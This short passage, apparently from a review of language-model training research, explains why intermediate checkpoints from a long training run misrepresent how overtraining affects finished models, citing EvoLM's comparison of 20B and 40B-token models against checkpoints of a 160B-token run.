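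Checkpoints are also an imperfect guide to how overtraining affects finished models. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained separately on 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse because the longer run had not yet completed its learning-rate schedule. A rising curve across checkpoints can therefore partly reflect the schedule. To isolate the effect of overtraining on ICL, researchers would need to compare finished models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.
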